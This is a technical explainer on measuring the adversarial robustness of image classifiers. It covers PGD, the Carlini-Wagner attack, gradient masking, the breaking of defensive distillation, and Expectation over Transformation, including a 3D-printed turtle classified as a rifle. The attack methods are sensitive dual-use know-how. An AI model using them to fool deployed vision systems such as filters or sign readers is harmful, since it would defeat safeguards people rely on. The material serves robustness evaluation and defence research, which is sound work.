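# AutoAttack and the Carlini-Wagner Attack with Expectation over Transformation: Measuring the Robustness of Vision Models

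## What an attack can measure about a classifier

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "lorry". A classifier that labels ordinary photographs accurately will often mislabel a photograph whose pixel values someone has deliberately altered very slightly. An adversarial example is an input altered in this way, within stated limits, so that the classifier gives a wrong label. Robustness is the ability to keep giving the right label under such changes. Researchers usually measure it by running an attack, which is a search for adversarial examples, on a set of test images and recording how often the search succeeds or how small a change it needs.

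The resulting figure depends on the search as well as on the classifier. Two searches are especially common. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks under a fixed limit on the size of the change.

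One reason to want such a measurement is security, since someone may try to fool a spam filter or a road-sign reader. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives another reason that applies even without an attacker, which is that a deliberate search for the worst case can find failures too rare for random testing to detect reliably. If a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting the failure, so they can hardly distinguish that system from one that never fails.

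### Logits, norms and budgets

The network receives a colour picture of h by w pixels as a list of 3hw numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It computes one score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which serve as probabilities. Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so the class with the largest logit is the prediction.

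The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong classes. Many attacks use the margin loss, which is the margin with its sign reversed, so it is negative when the model is right and positive when the model is wrong. A targeted attack, which must produce one particular wrong label, is harder than an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong label.

Calling a change to an image "slight" requires a way to measure its size. If δ is the list of changes to the pixel values, its ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value, however many values change. A perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed in a stated norm. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2.

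Each of these two budgets permits changes that the other forbids. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and moving every one of them by 8/255 changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. An attacker who uses the whole ℓ2 budget on a single value can move it by half its range, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ budget permits.

Neither AutoAttack nor the Carlini-Wagner attack faithfully models a real attacker. Carlini and colleagues call norm-bounded attacks a highly limited setting, but defend it because its rules are precise and a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. A model that withstands norm-bounded attacks may still fail under more realistic rules.

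An evaluation must also state what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its architecture, weights and any defence built around it. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs, which may be probabilities or just the label. Researchers normally assume white-box access when measuring robustness, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret.

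### Projected gradient descent

White-box access matters because it lets the attacker compute gradients. The gradient of a loss with respect to the image has one entry for each pixel value, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. An attack uses this gradient to change the image so that the loss increases while the weights stay fixed, whereas training uses gradients to adjust the weights so that the loss decreases.

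The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step: it moves every pixel value by ε in whichever direction increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. For an ℓ∞ budget the update is

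$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here x is the original image, xᵗ the altered image after t steps, y the correct label, θ the weights, L the loss, α the step size and S the set of allowed changes. Π is projection, which returns the image to the nearest allowed point if a step has moved it outside. In ℓ∞, projection cuts any pixel change larger than ε back to ε. In ℓ2, the attack steps along the gradient instead of its signs, and projection shrinks δ to length ε if it is longer. The attack also keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1.

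PGD can start from the original image or from a random point within the budget. Users often restart it several times because the loss has many separate peaks and a single run climbs only one. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture concerned the loss landscape of the networks they examined, and they acknowledged that one can never be certain an attack has found the worst example.

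### Robust accuracy and minimum distance

An attack can estimate two quantities, robust accuracy and minimum distance. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every change within the budget. The minimum distance for an image is the size of the smallest change that produces a wrong prediction. PGD in its usual form is a fixed-budget attack. It searches for any wrong prediction within the budget, so it estimates robust accuracy. The Carlini-Wagner attack is a minimum-norm attack and estimates minimum distance.

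Distances contain the other quantity. An image survives budget ε exactly when its minimum distance is greater than ε, so, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write it, robust accuracy over N images is

$$\rho^{\star}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[d^{\star}(x_i) > \varepsilon\right]$$

where d*(xᵢ) is the minimum distance of image i and the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. An image that the model already gets wrong has distance 0.

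Once the minimum distance for each test image is known, robust accuracy can be calculated at every ε without further attacks. Suppose five test images have minimum distances of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. Ordinary accuracy, at ε = 0, is 80%. Robust accuracy is 60% at ε = 0.2, 40% at ε = 0.35, 20% at ε = 0.5, and reaches zero at ε = 0.9.

Getting distances from a fixed-budget attack takes more work. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses a binary search on ε for each image, trying a smaller budget when the attack succeeds and a larger one when it fails. Ten rounds narrow the starting interval about a thousandfold but require running the attack ten times. The search also assumes that the attack succeeds at every budget above the smallest one that works. An adversarial example within one budget is also within every larger one, but an imperfect attack may miss it, and a single miss makes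 the search try larger budgets when it should try smaller ones.

Some papers reduce the list of distances to its mean or median, which discards much of the information in it. Two images with distances 0.3 and 0.3 have the same mean as two with distances 0 and 0.6, yet at ε = 0.2 the first pair gives 100% robust accuracy and the second 50%. Robust accuracy at a single budget also discards information, because the curves of two models can cross, so which model is more robust can depend on the budget. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models with AutoAttack at a range of ℓ2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places within that range.

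### One image, two models, two norms

The conversion from distances to robust accuracy works only within one norm. The exact distances for a linear model show why. If the margin at an image is m and the gradient of the margin is w, the boundary lies at distance m/‖w‖₂ in ℓ2 and m/‖w‖₁ in ℓ∞, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of w's entries. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives both formulas and builds an attack for neural networks by applying them repeatedly to a linear approximation of the network.

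This example compares two models, A and B, each with two classes and two input values, and ignores the limits on pixel values. Both have margin 1 at a given image. The margin's gradient is (3, 4) for model A and (5, 0) for model B.

The two models are equally robust in ℓ2, since both gradients have Euclidean length 5 and both distances are therefore 1/5 = 0.2. The shortest change against A lowers the two inputs by 0.12 and 0.16, which reduces the margin by 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1, to zero. The shortest change against B lowers the first input by 0.2 and leaves the second unchanged.

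In ℓ∞, the two distances differ. The entries of A's gradient add up to 7 and those of B's to 5, so A's distance is 1/7, about 0.143, while B's is still 0.2. At ε = 0.15, an attacker can reduce A's margin by 7 × 0.15 = 1.05, enough to flip the label, but can reduce B's by only 5 × 0.15 = 0.75. An ℓ∞ test at that budget therefore breaks A but not B, whereas no ℓ2 test could separate them at any budget.

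The difference comes from how many inputs each model relies on. An ℓ∞ attacker may change every input by the full budget at once, which does more harm to a model that relies on many inputs. The effect is mild with two inputs. In general, an ℓ2 distance of r guarantees only that the ℓ∞ distance lies between r/√n and r, where n is the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, √n is about 55.

Real models show the same dependence on the norm. Scionis and colleagues also ranked their 20 CIFAR-10 models by the area under the whole robustness curve, so that no choice of ε could affect the order. The top model under ℓ∞, which its developers had trained against ℓ∞ attacks, ranked sixteenth under ℓ2.

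### Why a failed attack proves nothing

A successful attack on a deterministic model shows that the model is not robust on the original image at that budget. Anyone can check this by running the model on the altered image and measuring the change. If an attack fails, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or the search missed one. Measured robust accuracy counts the image as robust in both cases, so it is an upper bound on the true value. The distance found by a minimum-norm attack is likewise an upper bound on the smallest adversarial change, because the search may have missed a smaller one.

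Researchers can compute the true value on small networks and see how loose the bound is. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) translates a network into a set of linear constraints with some yes-or-no variables. Given enough time, a solver either produces an adversarial example or proves that none exists. The paper compares the exact answer with PGD's on classifiers of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The four networks below share one architecture, and each was tested with a different ℓ∞ budget.

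| Budget ε | Robust accuracy by PGD | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% |

PGD was nearly exact at the smallest budget but overstated robustness by almost ten points at the largest. It was most likely to fail when the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example was close to ε, because only a small part of the allowed region then contains adversarial examples.

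Minimum-norm attacks have the same weakness. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) compared the Carlini-Wagner attack's results with the provably smallest changes on a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden units. In the ℓ∞ experiments that their verification program finished, the provable minimum was on average about 12% smaller than the distance the attack had found, but in many individual cases it was 30% or 40% smaller. The attack had reached a local minimum, a point from which every small step looks worse although a better point exists elsewhere. Starting from randomly shifted points did not help much.

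Exact methods of this kind do not scale to the large networks that most evaluations concern, so the only check on an attack there is a stronger attack. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, tested 42 pretrained vision models at a fixed ℓ2 budget of 0.25 and varied only the number of PGD steps. They counted an image as surviving if, after the attack, the correct class still scored higher than the class that had been its closest rival on the unaltered image. For ViT-B/16, 60.1% of the correctly classified images survived 10 steps and 8.4% survived 200, while DINO ViT-S/16 lost only 2 percentage points. The 10-step score did not predict which models would lose the most by 200 steps, as its rank correlation with the size of the drop was −0.006.

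Comparing models by upper bounds can mislead. If model A scores 60% and model B scores 50%, B's true robust accuracy is at most 50%, but A's could be 40%. Scionis and colleagues propose rejecting a new model once its curve under an attack with fewer queries falls below an established model's curve under an attack with more queries. Further queries can only lower the new model's curve, but the established model's curve is also an upper bound. The method therefore shows which model has the better measured score, but showing which is truly more robust would require a proven lower bound for the established model.

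### Gradient masking and randomised classifiers

Some attacks fail because of gradient masking, where a model's gradients mislead or stall the attack even though adversarial examples exist. Gradient masking makes these examples harder to find without making the model more robust.

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) gave an early demonstration using a black-box attack. The attacker trained a substitute model, used its gradients to compute adversarial examples and sent them to the target. The target's training had included adversarial examples with a variation of 0.15, but it still misclassified up to 71.25% of the transferred examples. Training with a variation of 0.3 stopped the attack. The paper suggests that the weaker training flattened the model only in the immediate neighbourhood of each image, which spoils the local gradient but doesn't remove the adversarial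 examples slightly further out.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, sorted the ways in which a defence's design can cause masking into three forms:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. A defence that rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels has this effect, because the output of rounding does not move at all under most small changes and then jumps. Numerical instability can do the same by accident.
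- Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. The gradient an attack computes belongs to one random outcome, and the model may use another when it classifies the image.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise in very deep computations, for instance when a defence runs a network many times over and feeds each output back in. The gradient is a product of one factor per stage. Fifty factors of 0.5 multiply to less than a trillionth, and fifty factors of 1.5 to more than half a billion, so the attack receives either almost nothing or a number too large to use.

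Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on one of these effects. The researchers broke six of those seven completely and the other partially, using attacks adapted to each effect and staying within the limits set out in each defence's paper.

Training can produce masking unintentionally, because a model trained on examples from a weak attack can lower its loss by disrupting that attack. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) likens this to reward hacking, in which a learning system raises its score without doing the intended task, and treats masking as a matter of degree. A modest amount may leave the accuracy measured under attack a few points too high without producing obvious signs that the attack has failed.

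A randomised classifier uses fresh random numbers each time it classifies an image, so its gradients are stochastic. The randomness may be inside the network, or the model may first transform the image at random, for example by resizing it or adding noise. Each sample of the randomness is called a draw, and two draws can give the same image different labels. A white-box attacker knows the distribution of the draws but not which one the model will use. The upper-bound argument no longer holds, because an altered image that fools the model on one draw may get the correct label on the next. Robust accuracy is undefined until someone specifies how to get a single prediction from the draws.

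## The Carlini-Wagner attack: finding the smallest change

The attack that Carlini and Wagner introduced assumes a deterministic network, one that always gives the same image the same logits. (For a randomised classifier, an attacker combines it with Expectation over Transformation, which averages over many draws.) In its original form the attack is targeted. The attacker picks a wrong class t and looks for the smallest change δ that makes the network predict t. In ℓ2 the problem is

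$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x+\delta)=t, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

where C(x+δ) is the predicted label and n is the number of pixel values. An attacker who will accept any wrong label can run the search once for each wrong class and keep the closest result. A single untargeted run costs less but, according to Carlini and Wagner, is often less accurate.

### Turning the constraint into a loss

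Gradient descent cannot use the condition on the label directly, because the label stays the same under most small changes and then jumps. Carlini and Wagner replace the condition with a function f that is zero or less exactly when the network predicts t, and add this function to the distance:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

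The constant c sets how much distance the search will accept in exchange for a lower f. For f they use the logits. If Zᵢ(x′) is the logit of class i for the altered image x′, then

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\right)$$

With κ = 0, f is the amount by which the target class's logit falls below the highest other logit, and it is zero once the target's logit is at least as high as the others. The untargeted version replaces this difference with the margin. Lowering the margin is the same as raising the margin loss, which is why many papers call the margin loss the "CW loss".

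Model A from the earlier two-input example shows what c does. Its margin is 1, the margin's gradient is (3, 4), and the shortest adversarial change has length 0.2. The attack minimises

$$\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 + c \cdot \max(1 + 3\delta_1 + 4\delta_2,\ 0)$$

If c is below 0.08, the minimum falls short of the boundary. At c = 0.04, for example, the best change is (−0.06, −0.08), which has length 0.1 and leaves a margin of 0.5. The minimum is at the exact answer, (−0.12, −0.16), when c is 0.08 or more. The two logits tie at that point, so in practice the attack has to go slightly further.

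The confidence parameter κ makes the search continue past the boundary until the target leads by κ. Setting κ = 1 for model A doubles the length of the change to 0.4. An evaluator who wants minimum distances therefore needs κ = 0, as *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) specifies. Larger values help when the attacker computes an image on one network and uses it against another, because an image that barely crosses the first network's boundary may not cross the second's. Carlini and Wagner trained two digit classifiers on separate halves of MNIST and found that the share of images fooling both rose steadily with κ, reaching nearly 100% at about κ = 20.

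### Keeping the pixels valid

The altered pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. PGD enforces this by cutting back any value that has left the range. Carlini and Wagner instead rewrite the image in terms of a new variable v, which can take any value:

$$x'_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(v_i) + 1\right)$$

The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so x′ᵢ always lies between 0 and 1 and the search over v needs no limits. An exactly black or white pixel would correspond to an infinite v, so the implementation stretches the range by a tiny amount. The complete ℓ2 attack is then

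$$\min_{v}\ \left\|\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(v)+1) - x\right\|_2^2 + c \cdot f\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(v)+1)\right)$$

Carlini and Wagner considered two alternatives. Projected descent clips pixel values to the valid range after every step, which can disturb optimisers that use momentum from earlier steps, because the clipping changes the image after the optimiser has updated it. Clipped descent lets the variables leave the range and clips them only when computing the loss. A variable that has gone far outside the range then has a gradient of zero, so gradient steps cannot bring it back.

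### Running the search

For a given c, the attack minimises this expression with Adam, a gradient method that adapts its step size to each variable. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum reached equally good solutions, but much more slowly. In 92% of cases, Adam came within 5% of its final result in 1,000 iterations.

Carlini and Wagner use a binary search to find the smallest c that succeeds, running the whole optimisation again for each value. On MNIST, values below 0.1 rarely produced an adversarial example, whereas values above 1 always did but with larger changes. In model A, a large c does not make the exact minimum worse. In a real network, it makes the first steps follow whatever direction lowers f fastest, regardless of distance, and the optimisation can end in a poor local minimum. The distance at the smallest successful c was within 5% of the distance at the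 best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

Even with a good c, gradient descent can stop at a local minimum. To reduce this risk, the attack can start from several random points in a ball around the original image. The ball's radius is the distance from the image to the closest adversarial example found so far. Carlini and colleagues estimate that random starts could reduce the distance by 10%, and recommend checking at least once whether they change the result.

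Image files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the attack's changes can be so small that rounding undoes them. When that happens, the attack adjusts one pixel value at a time until the image is adversarial again. Carlini and Wagner report that this repair never failed.

### Seven losses and three ways to limit pixels

Carlini and Wagner chose the logit margin by experiment. They compared seven candidates for f, each with all three ways of limiting pixel values, on 1,000 random instances. Each run tried 20 values of c with 10,000 Adam iterations per value, for a total of 200,000 iterations per image and target.

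The table gives the MNIST results with the tanh method. Each cell holds the mean ℓ2 distance and, in brackets, the share of attacks that succeeded. The average case uses a random wrong class as the target. The best and worst cases use the easiest and hardest wrong class for each image.

| Loss | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
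| Difference of probabilities | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| Difference of probabilities, smoothed | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| Target's probability, compared with 0.5 | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| Logarithm of the target's probability | 1.97 (100%) | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
| Logit margin | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| Logit margin, smoothed | 1.96 (100%) | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

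Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to a chosen label. Attacks that used it made changes 25% to 29% larger than attacks that used the logit margin. Carlini and Wagner call it the worst performer, but it always succeeded, while three of the other losses failed on most of the hardest targets. The mean distances for those three look small only because they leave out the failed attacks and so cover only the images that were easiest to attack.

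The method for limiting pixels mattered less, so the experiment supports the choice of loss much more strongly than the choice of tanh. With the logit margin, projected descent gave 1.95, 3.41 and 5.89 in the three cases, slightly better than tanh in two of them. Clipped descent was clearly worse, at 2.18, 4.11 and 7.50.

### Why no single c suits cross-entropy

To explain the result, Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from each image to its adversarial example. The target's logit changes almost linearly along this line, with a correlation above 0.9, but its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat while the network is confident and steep near the boundary. On the flat part, the gradient of the loss is tiny, so the search stays at the original image unless c is large enough to compensate.

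For cross-entropy, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth, at the original image and 1/2 at the closest adversarial example. A c of about a million is enough to start the search, but near the boundary it is half a million times larger than it needs to be, so the distance term has almost no influence. A smaller c would balance the two terms near the boundary, but the search would never get there.

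A two-class network gives similar numbers. Let g be the correct class's logit minus the other class's logit. The logarithm of the correct class's probability has slope 1/(1 + eᵍ) with respect to g, which is about 1/1,200,000 at g = 14 and 1/2 at g = 0. The logit margin is g itself, so its slope is 1 everywhere and the same c works throughout the search.

This calculation applies to cross-entropy on the correct label, which an untargeted attack tries to increase. Carlini and Wagner write their loss with the target's label, and in the two-class network that version has a slope close to 1 at the start, so their explanation does not fit it well. The results in the table are consistent with this, since the logarithm of the target's probability came within 7% of the logit margin in all three cases. The problem seems to be losses that go flat when the network is confident, which a loss computed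 from probabilities doesn't have to do.

### The ℓ0 and ℓ∞ versions

The ℓ0 norm counts changed pixels, and gradient descent cannot minimise a count, so Carlini and Wagner run the ℓ2 attack repeatedly. After each run, they multiply each pixel's change by the gradient of f at that pixel to estimate how much the change contributed. They restore the pixel that contributed least to its original value, prevent the attack from changing it again, and repeat until the ℓ2 attack fails. Choosing the pixel by the size of its change alone left 1.5 times as many altered pixels in the final image.

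In ℓ∞ the difficulty is that the norm depends only on the largest change. Descent reduces that one while another grows past it, and the two can take turns indefinitely. The ℓ∞ version replaces the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ:

$$\min_{\delta}\ c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \max(\delta_i - \tau,\ 0)$$

The threshold starts at 1 and shrinks by 10% each time all the changes fit below it. On Inception v3, a classifier for the large ImageNet photograph collection, this version could produce any chosen label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value.

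Most evaluations use the ℓ2 version. Carlini and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for ℓ2 and PGD for ℓ∞.

### Defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner used the attack to test defensive distillation, a defence that Papernot and colleagues had proposed. It uses a temperature T, which divides the logits before softmax. A higher temperature spreads the probabilities more evenly. The developer first trains a network at a high temperature, such as T = 100, and runs it on the training images to get a full set of class probabilities for each one. A second network of the same size is then trained to reproduce those probabilities, also at T = 100. The developer sets the temperature back to 1 when deploying the second network.

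Papernot and colleagues attacked the result with their own method, which changes a few pixels at a time and tries to keep the total low. On MNIST, its success rate fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100.

The defence made the logits much larger. During training, the network could produce confident probabilities only if its logits were large enough to stay large after division by 100. Without the division, softmax receives them at full size. Carlini and Wagner summed the absolute values of the logits for each image and found an average of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in the distilled one.

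Logits this large stall an attack that works with probabilities. If the gap between two logits grows from 2 to 200, the lower-scoring class's probability falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the probability to zero and the gradient usually becomes zero too, which is a form of gradient masking.

Attacking the logits avoids the rounding, but the earlier attack still failed because it weighs changes in all the logits equally, including those of classes the model is very unlikely to predict. It may reject a useful pixel because changing that pixel also raises the logit of one of these classes, and larger logits make this flaw worse.

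In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) restored the earlier attack with a small repair. They divided the logits by T again before computing gradients and simplified how the attack picks pixels. The repaired attack succeeded on 96.4% of images against the distilled network, changing 36.4 pixels on average, and on 86% against an ordinary network.

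The full Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on 100% of images in all three norms, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, without being adjusted for the defence. It never computes softmax, so its gradients don't round to zero. Making the logits 100 times larger multiplies f by 100, which has the same effect as multiplying c by 100, and the binary search over c compensates.

The 0.5% and 100% success rates are not directly comparable, because the earlier attack stopped after changing 112 pixels, whereas Carlini and Wagner counted a success however large the change was. But the defence also failed by the stricter standard. On distilled MNIST networks, the ℓ0 attack changed an average of 19 pixels for a random target, compared with 16 on ordinary networks, and 36 for the hardest target.

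On CIFAR-10, distillation raised the average ℓ2 distance to the easiest wrong class from 0.17 to 0.36, which is still below the usual budget of 0.5. Raising the temperature did not help. Across MNIST networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100, the correlation between temperature and average distance was −0.05.

Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using its gradients. They computed adversarial examples on an ordinary network and tested them on a distilled one. Nearly all of them fooled the distilled network once κ reached 40, whereas a κ of 20 had been enough for transfer between two ordinary networks.

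### Two attacks called "CW"

Papers use "CW" or "C&W" for two different procedures. One is the full minimum-norm attack, with its distance term and its search over c. The other is PGD with the margin loss, which uses only the loss from that attack, as L in the PGD update from the previous section.

PGD with the margin loss is therefore a fixed-budget attack that gives robust accuracy at one ε, while the full Carlini-Wagner attack gives a distance for every image. *AttackBench* (2024) points out that the full attack's task is harder, because it must both find an adversarial example and make the change as small as possible.

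A 2026 study of CLIP uses the name in the fixed-budget sense. CLIP is a model that matches images with text, and it classifies a picture by finding the class description that fits best. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, add small trained networks that let the image and text sides of the model correct each other. Their "CW-ℓ∞" test is a margin-based attack at ε = 1/255. Over eight datasets, average robust accuracy was 60.40% for their defence, 53.40% for the strongest rival and 4.18% for plain CLIP. (Their text puts the lead over the rival at 10 points, but these averages differ by 7.)

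Because the budget is stated, readers can compare these figures with other ℓ∞ results at 1/255. Under ten-step PGD with cross-entropy, at the same budget and on the same eight datasets, Liu and colleagues' defence averages 61.70%. Their "CW" result therefore shows how the defence responds to a different loss, but it does not measure minimum distances and should not be compared with an ℓ2 Carlini-Wagner result as if both came from the same attack.

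### "Robust accuracy under CW" without a budget

The full attack does not limit the size of the change, so in principle it should always succeed, if necessary by turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a lorry. Carlini and colleagues therefore regard a success rate below 100% as a sign that the attack was applied incorrectly. They recommend reporting the mean or median distance, or stating a threshold and counting every larger change as a failed attack.

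*KAN-Robust-Bench* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2026) reports robust accuracy under the ℓ2 attack without stating a threshold. It tests Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which learn their activation functions during training. The attack uses nine search steps over c, 1,000 iterations per search step, a step size of 0.01 and κ = 0. The three undefended CIFAR-10 networks score between 24.51% and 27.82% under this attack, and between 2% and 8% under ℓ∞ PGD at 8/255.

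Unless the authors applied an unstated threshold, such a score is the share of images for which the search, with those settings, did not end in a wrong prediction, and it does not correspond to any ε on the robustness curve.

The paper's PGD results show that many of these failures were avoidable. KANICE, one of the undefended networks, scores 27.82% under the Carlini-Wagner attack and 6.08% under PGD with three restarts. So for at least 21% of the test images, PGD found an adversarial example and the unlimited attack did not. The search may have tried too narrow a range of c, or some images may have ended so close to the boundary that small numerical errors restored the correct label, which is a risk when κ = 0.

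Scores like these can reverse the ranking of defences. Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, raises KANICE's accuracy under PGD from about 6% to about 38% but lowers its score under the Carlini-Wagner attack from 27.82% to 20.71%. The lower score could equally mean that the training made the network easier to fool or that the attack's search failed less often on the trained network.

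The same problem affects Meymani and Razavi-Far's conclusion about randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. They call it particularly suitable against this kind of attack, and a smoothed network gets their highest score, 72.58% on a dataset of photographed house numbers, but the same network scores 72.09% without the defence. They also computed the adversarial images on the underlying network, without the noise and the vote, then tested them on the smoothed classifier. An image that barely crosses one classifier's boundary can easily be classified correctly by another.

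Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) report results from the same attack more clearly in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, which examines image classifiers that subtract one attention map from another to suppress irrelevant detail. For PGD and AutoAttack in ℓ∞, they report success rates at stated budgets. For the ℓ2 Carlini-Wagner attack, they report how large a change it takes to reach 100% success, and they find that deeper versions of the network require larger changes. This figure is a distance, so it can be interpreted without a budget. However, it depends entirely on the hardest image in the test set, and one poor search can inflate it. The median distance would be less sensitive to a single image.

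## Expectation over Transformation, and how it joins the Carlini-Wagner attack

The Carlini-Wagner attack needs one fixed function to minimise. For a randomised classifier, Expectation over Transformation (EOT) provides that function by averaging the attack's objective over the classifier's random draws. EOT was originally designed to fool a classifier with an object that a camera sees from a different angle each time.

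### A turtle that looks like a rifle

Adversarial images often stop working once someone prints and photographs them, because angle, distance, lighting and camera noise all change the pixel values. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, included these changes in the search itself. Let t be a function that turns the attacker's image x′ into what the classifier receives, for instance a rotation followed by some noise, and let T be the distribution that t comes from. EOT looks for a single x′ that works well on average over T:

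$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[\log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x')) - \lambda\,\|\mathrm{LAB}(t(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\|_2\right]$$

The first term is the average log-probability of the target label. The second penalises visible change using LAB, a colour space in which Euclidean distance roughly matches the difference a person sees. The researchers followed Carlini and Wagner in using a penalty instead of a hard limit. A larger λ favours smaller changes, which is the opposite of the effect of a larger c.

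For a solid object, x is the colour pattern on the surface and t renders the object in a random pose. Once the pose is fixed, each rendered pixel is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the attack can compute gradients through the rendering. Each step averaged over 40 poses and reused up to 80% of them from the previous step to save rendering time. The researchers tried several values of λ and tested the results on 100 random transformations that the search had not used, aiming for the target label on at least 90% of them.

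They then added camera noise, lighting and the printer's colour errors to the simulated transformations, and 3D-printed a turtle with "rifle" as a randomly chosen target. Of 100 photographs of the turtle from varied viewpoints, the classifier labelled 82 "rifle", gave 16 another wrong label and classified 2 correctly. For a baseball with the target "espresso", the corresponding counts were 59, 31 and 10. The classifier recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. In simulated tests of 200 combinations of object and target, the classifier gave the target label in 83.4% of poses on average, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points, so some patterns worked much less well than others. A wider range of transformations generally required a larger change to the surface.

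### From viewpoints to randomised defences

A defence that transforms each image at random before classifying it creates the same difficulty for an attacker as a moving camera. In their study of nine ICLR 2018 defences, Athalye and colleagues therefore applied EOT to the randomised ones. The method rests on an identity:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[f(t(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[\nabla_x f(t(x))\right]$$

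The attacker wants the gradient of the average over every possible draw. This equals the average of the gradients for the individual draws, provided that the probabilities of the draws do not depend on the image. The attacker can therefore estimate it easily by sampling some draws, computing an ordinary gradient for each and taking the mean.

A model that tosses a coin shows why averaging the gradient helps. The model has two inputs, which the attacker changes by δ₁ and δ₂. Its margin is 1 + 5δ₁ on heads and 1 + 5δ₂ on tails. An attacker who samples only heads and follows that gradient lowers the first input by 0.2, which brings the margin to zero on heads but leaves it at 1 on tails. The averaged gradient is (2.5, 2.5), so an attacker who follows it lowers both inputs, and lowering each by 0.2 brings both margins to zero.

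EOT samples from the distribution of the model's randomness, so it relies on the usual white-box assumption for randomised models, that the attacker knows this distribution but not the test-time draw. For the turtle, the researchers used a distribution that approximated the physical world. Against a defence in software, a white-box attacker can run the defender's code and sample from the exact distribution.

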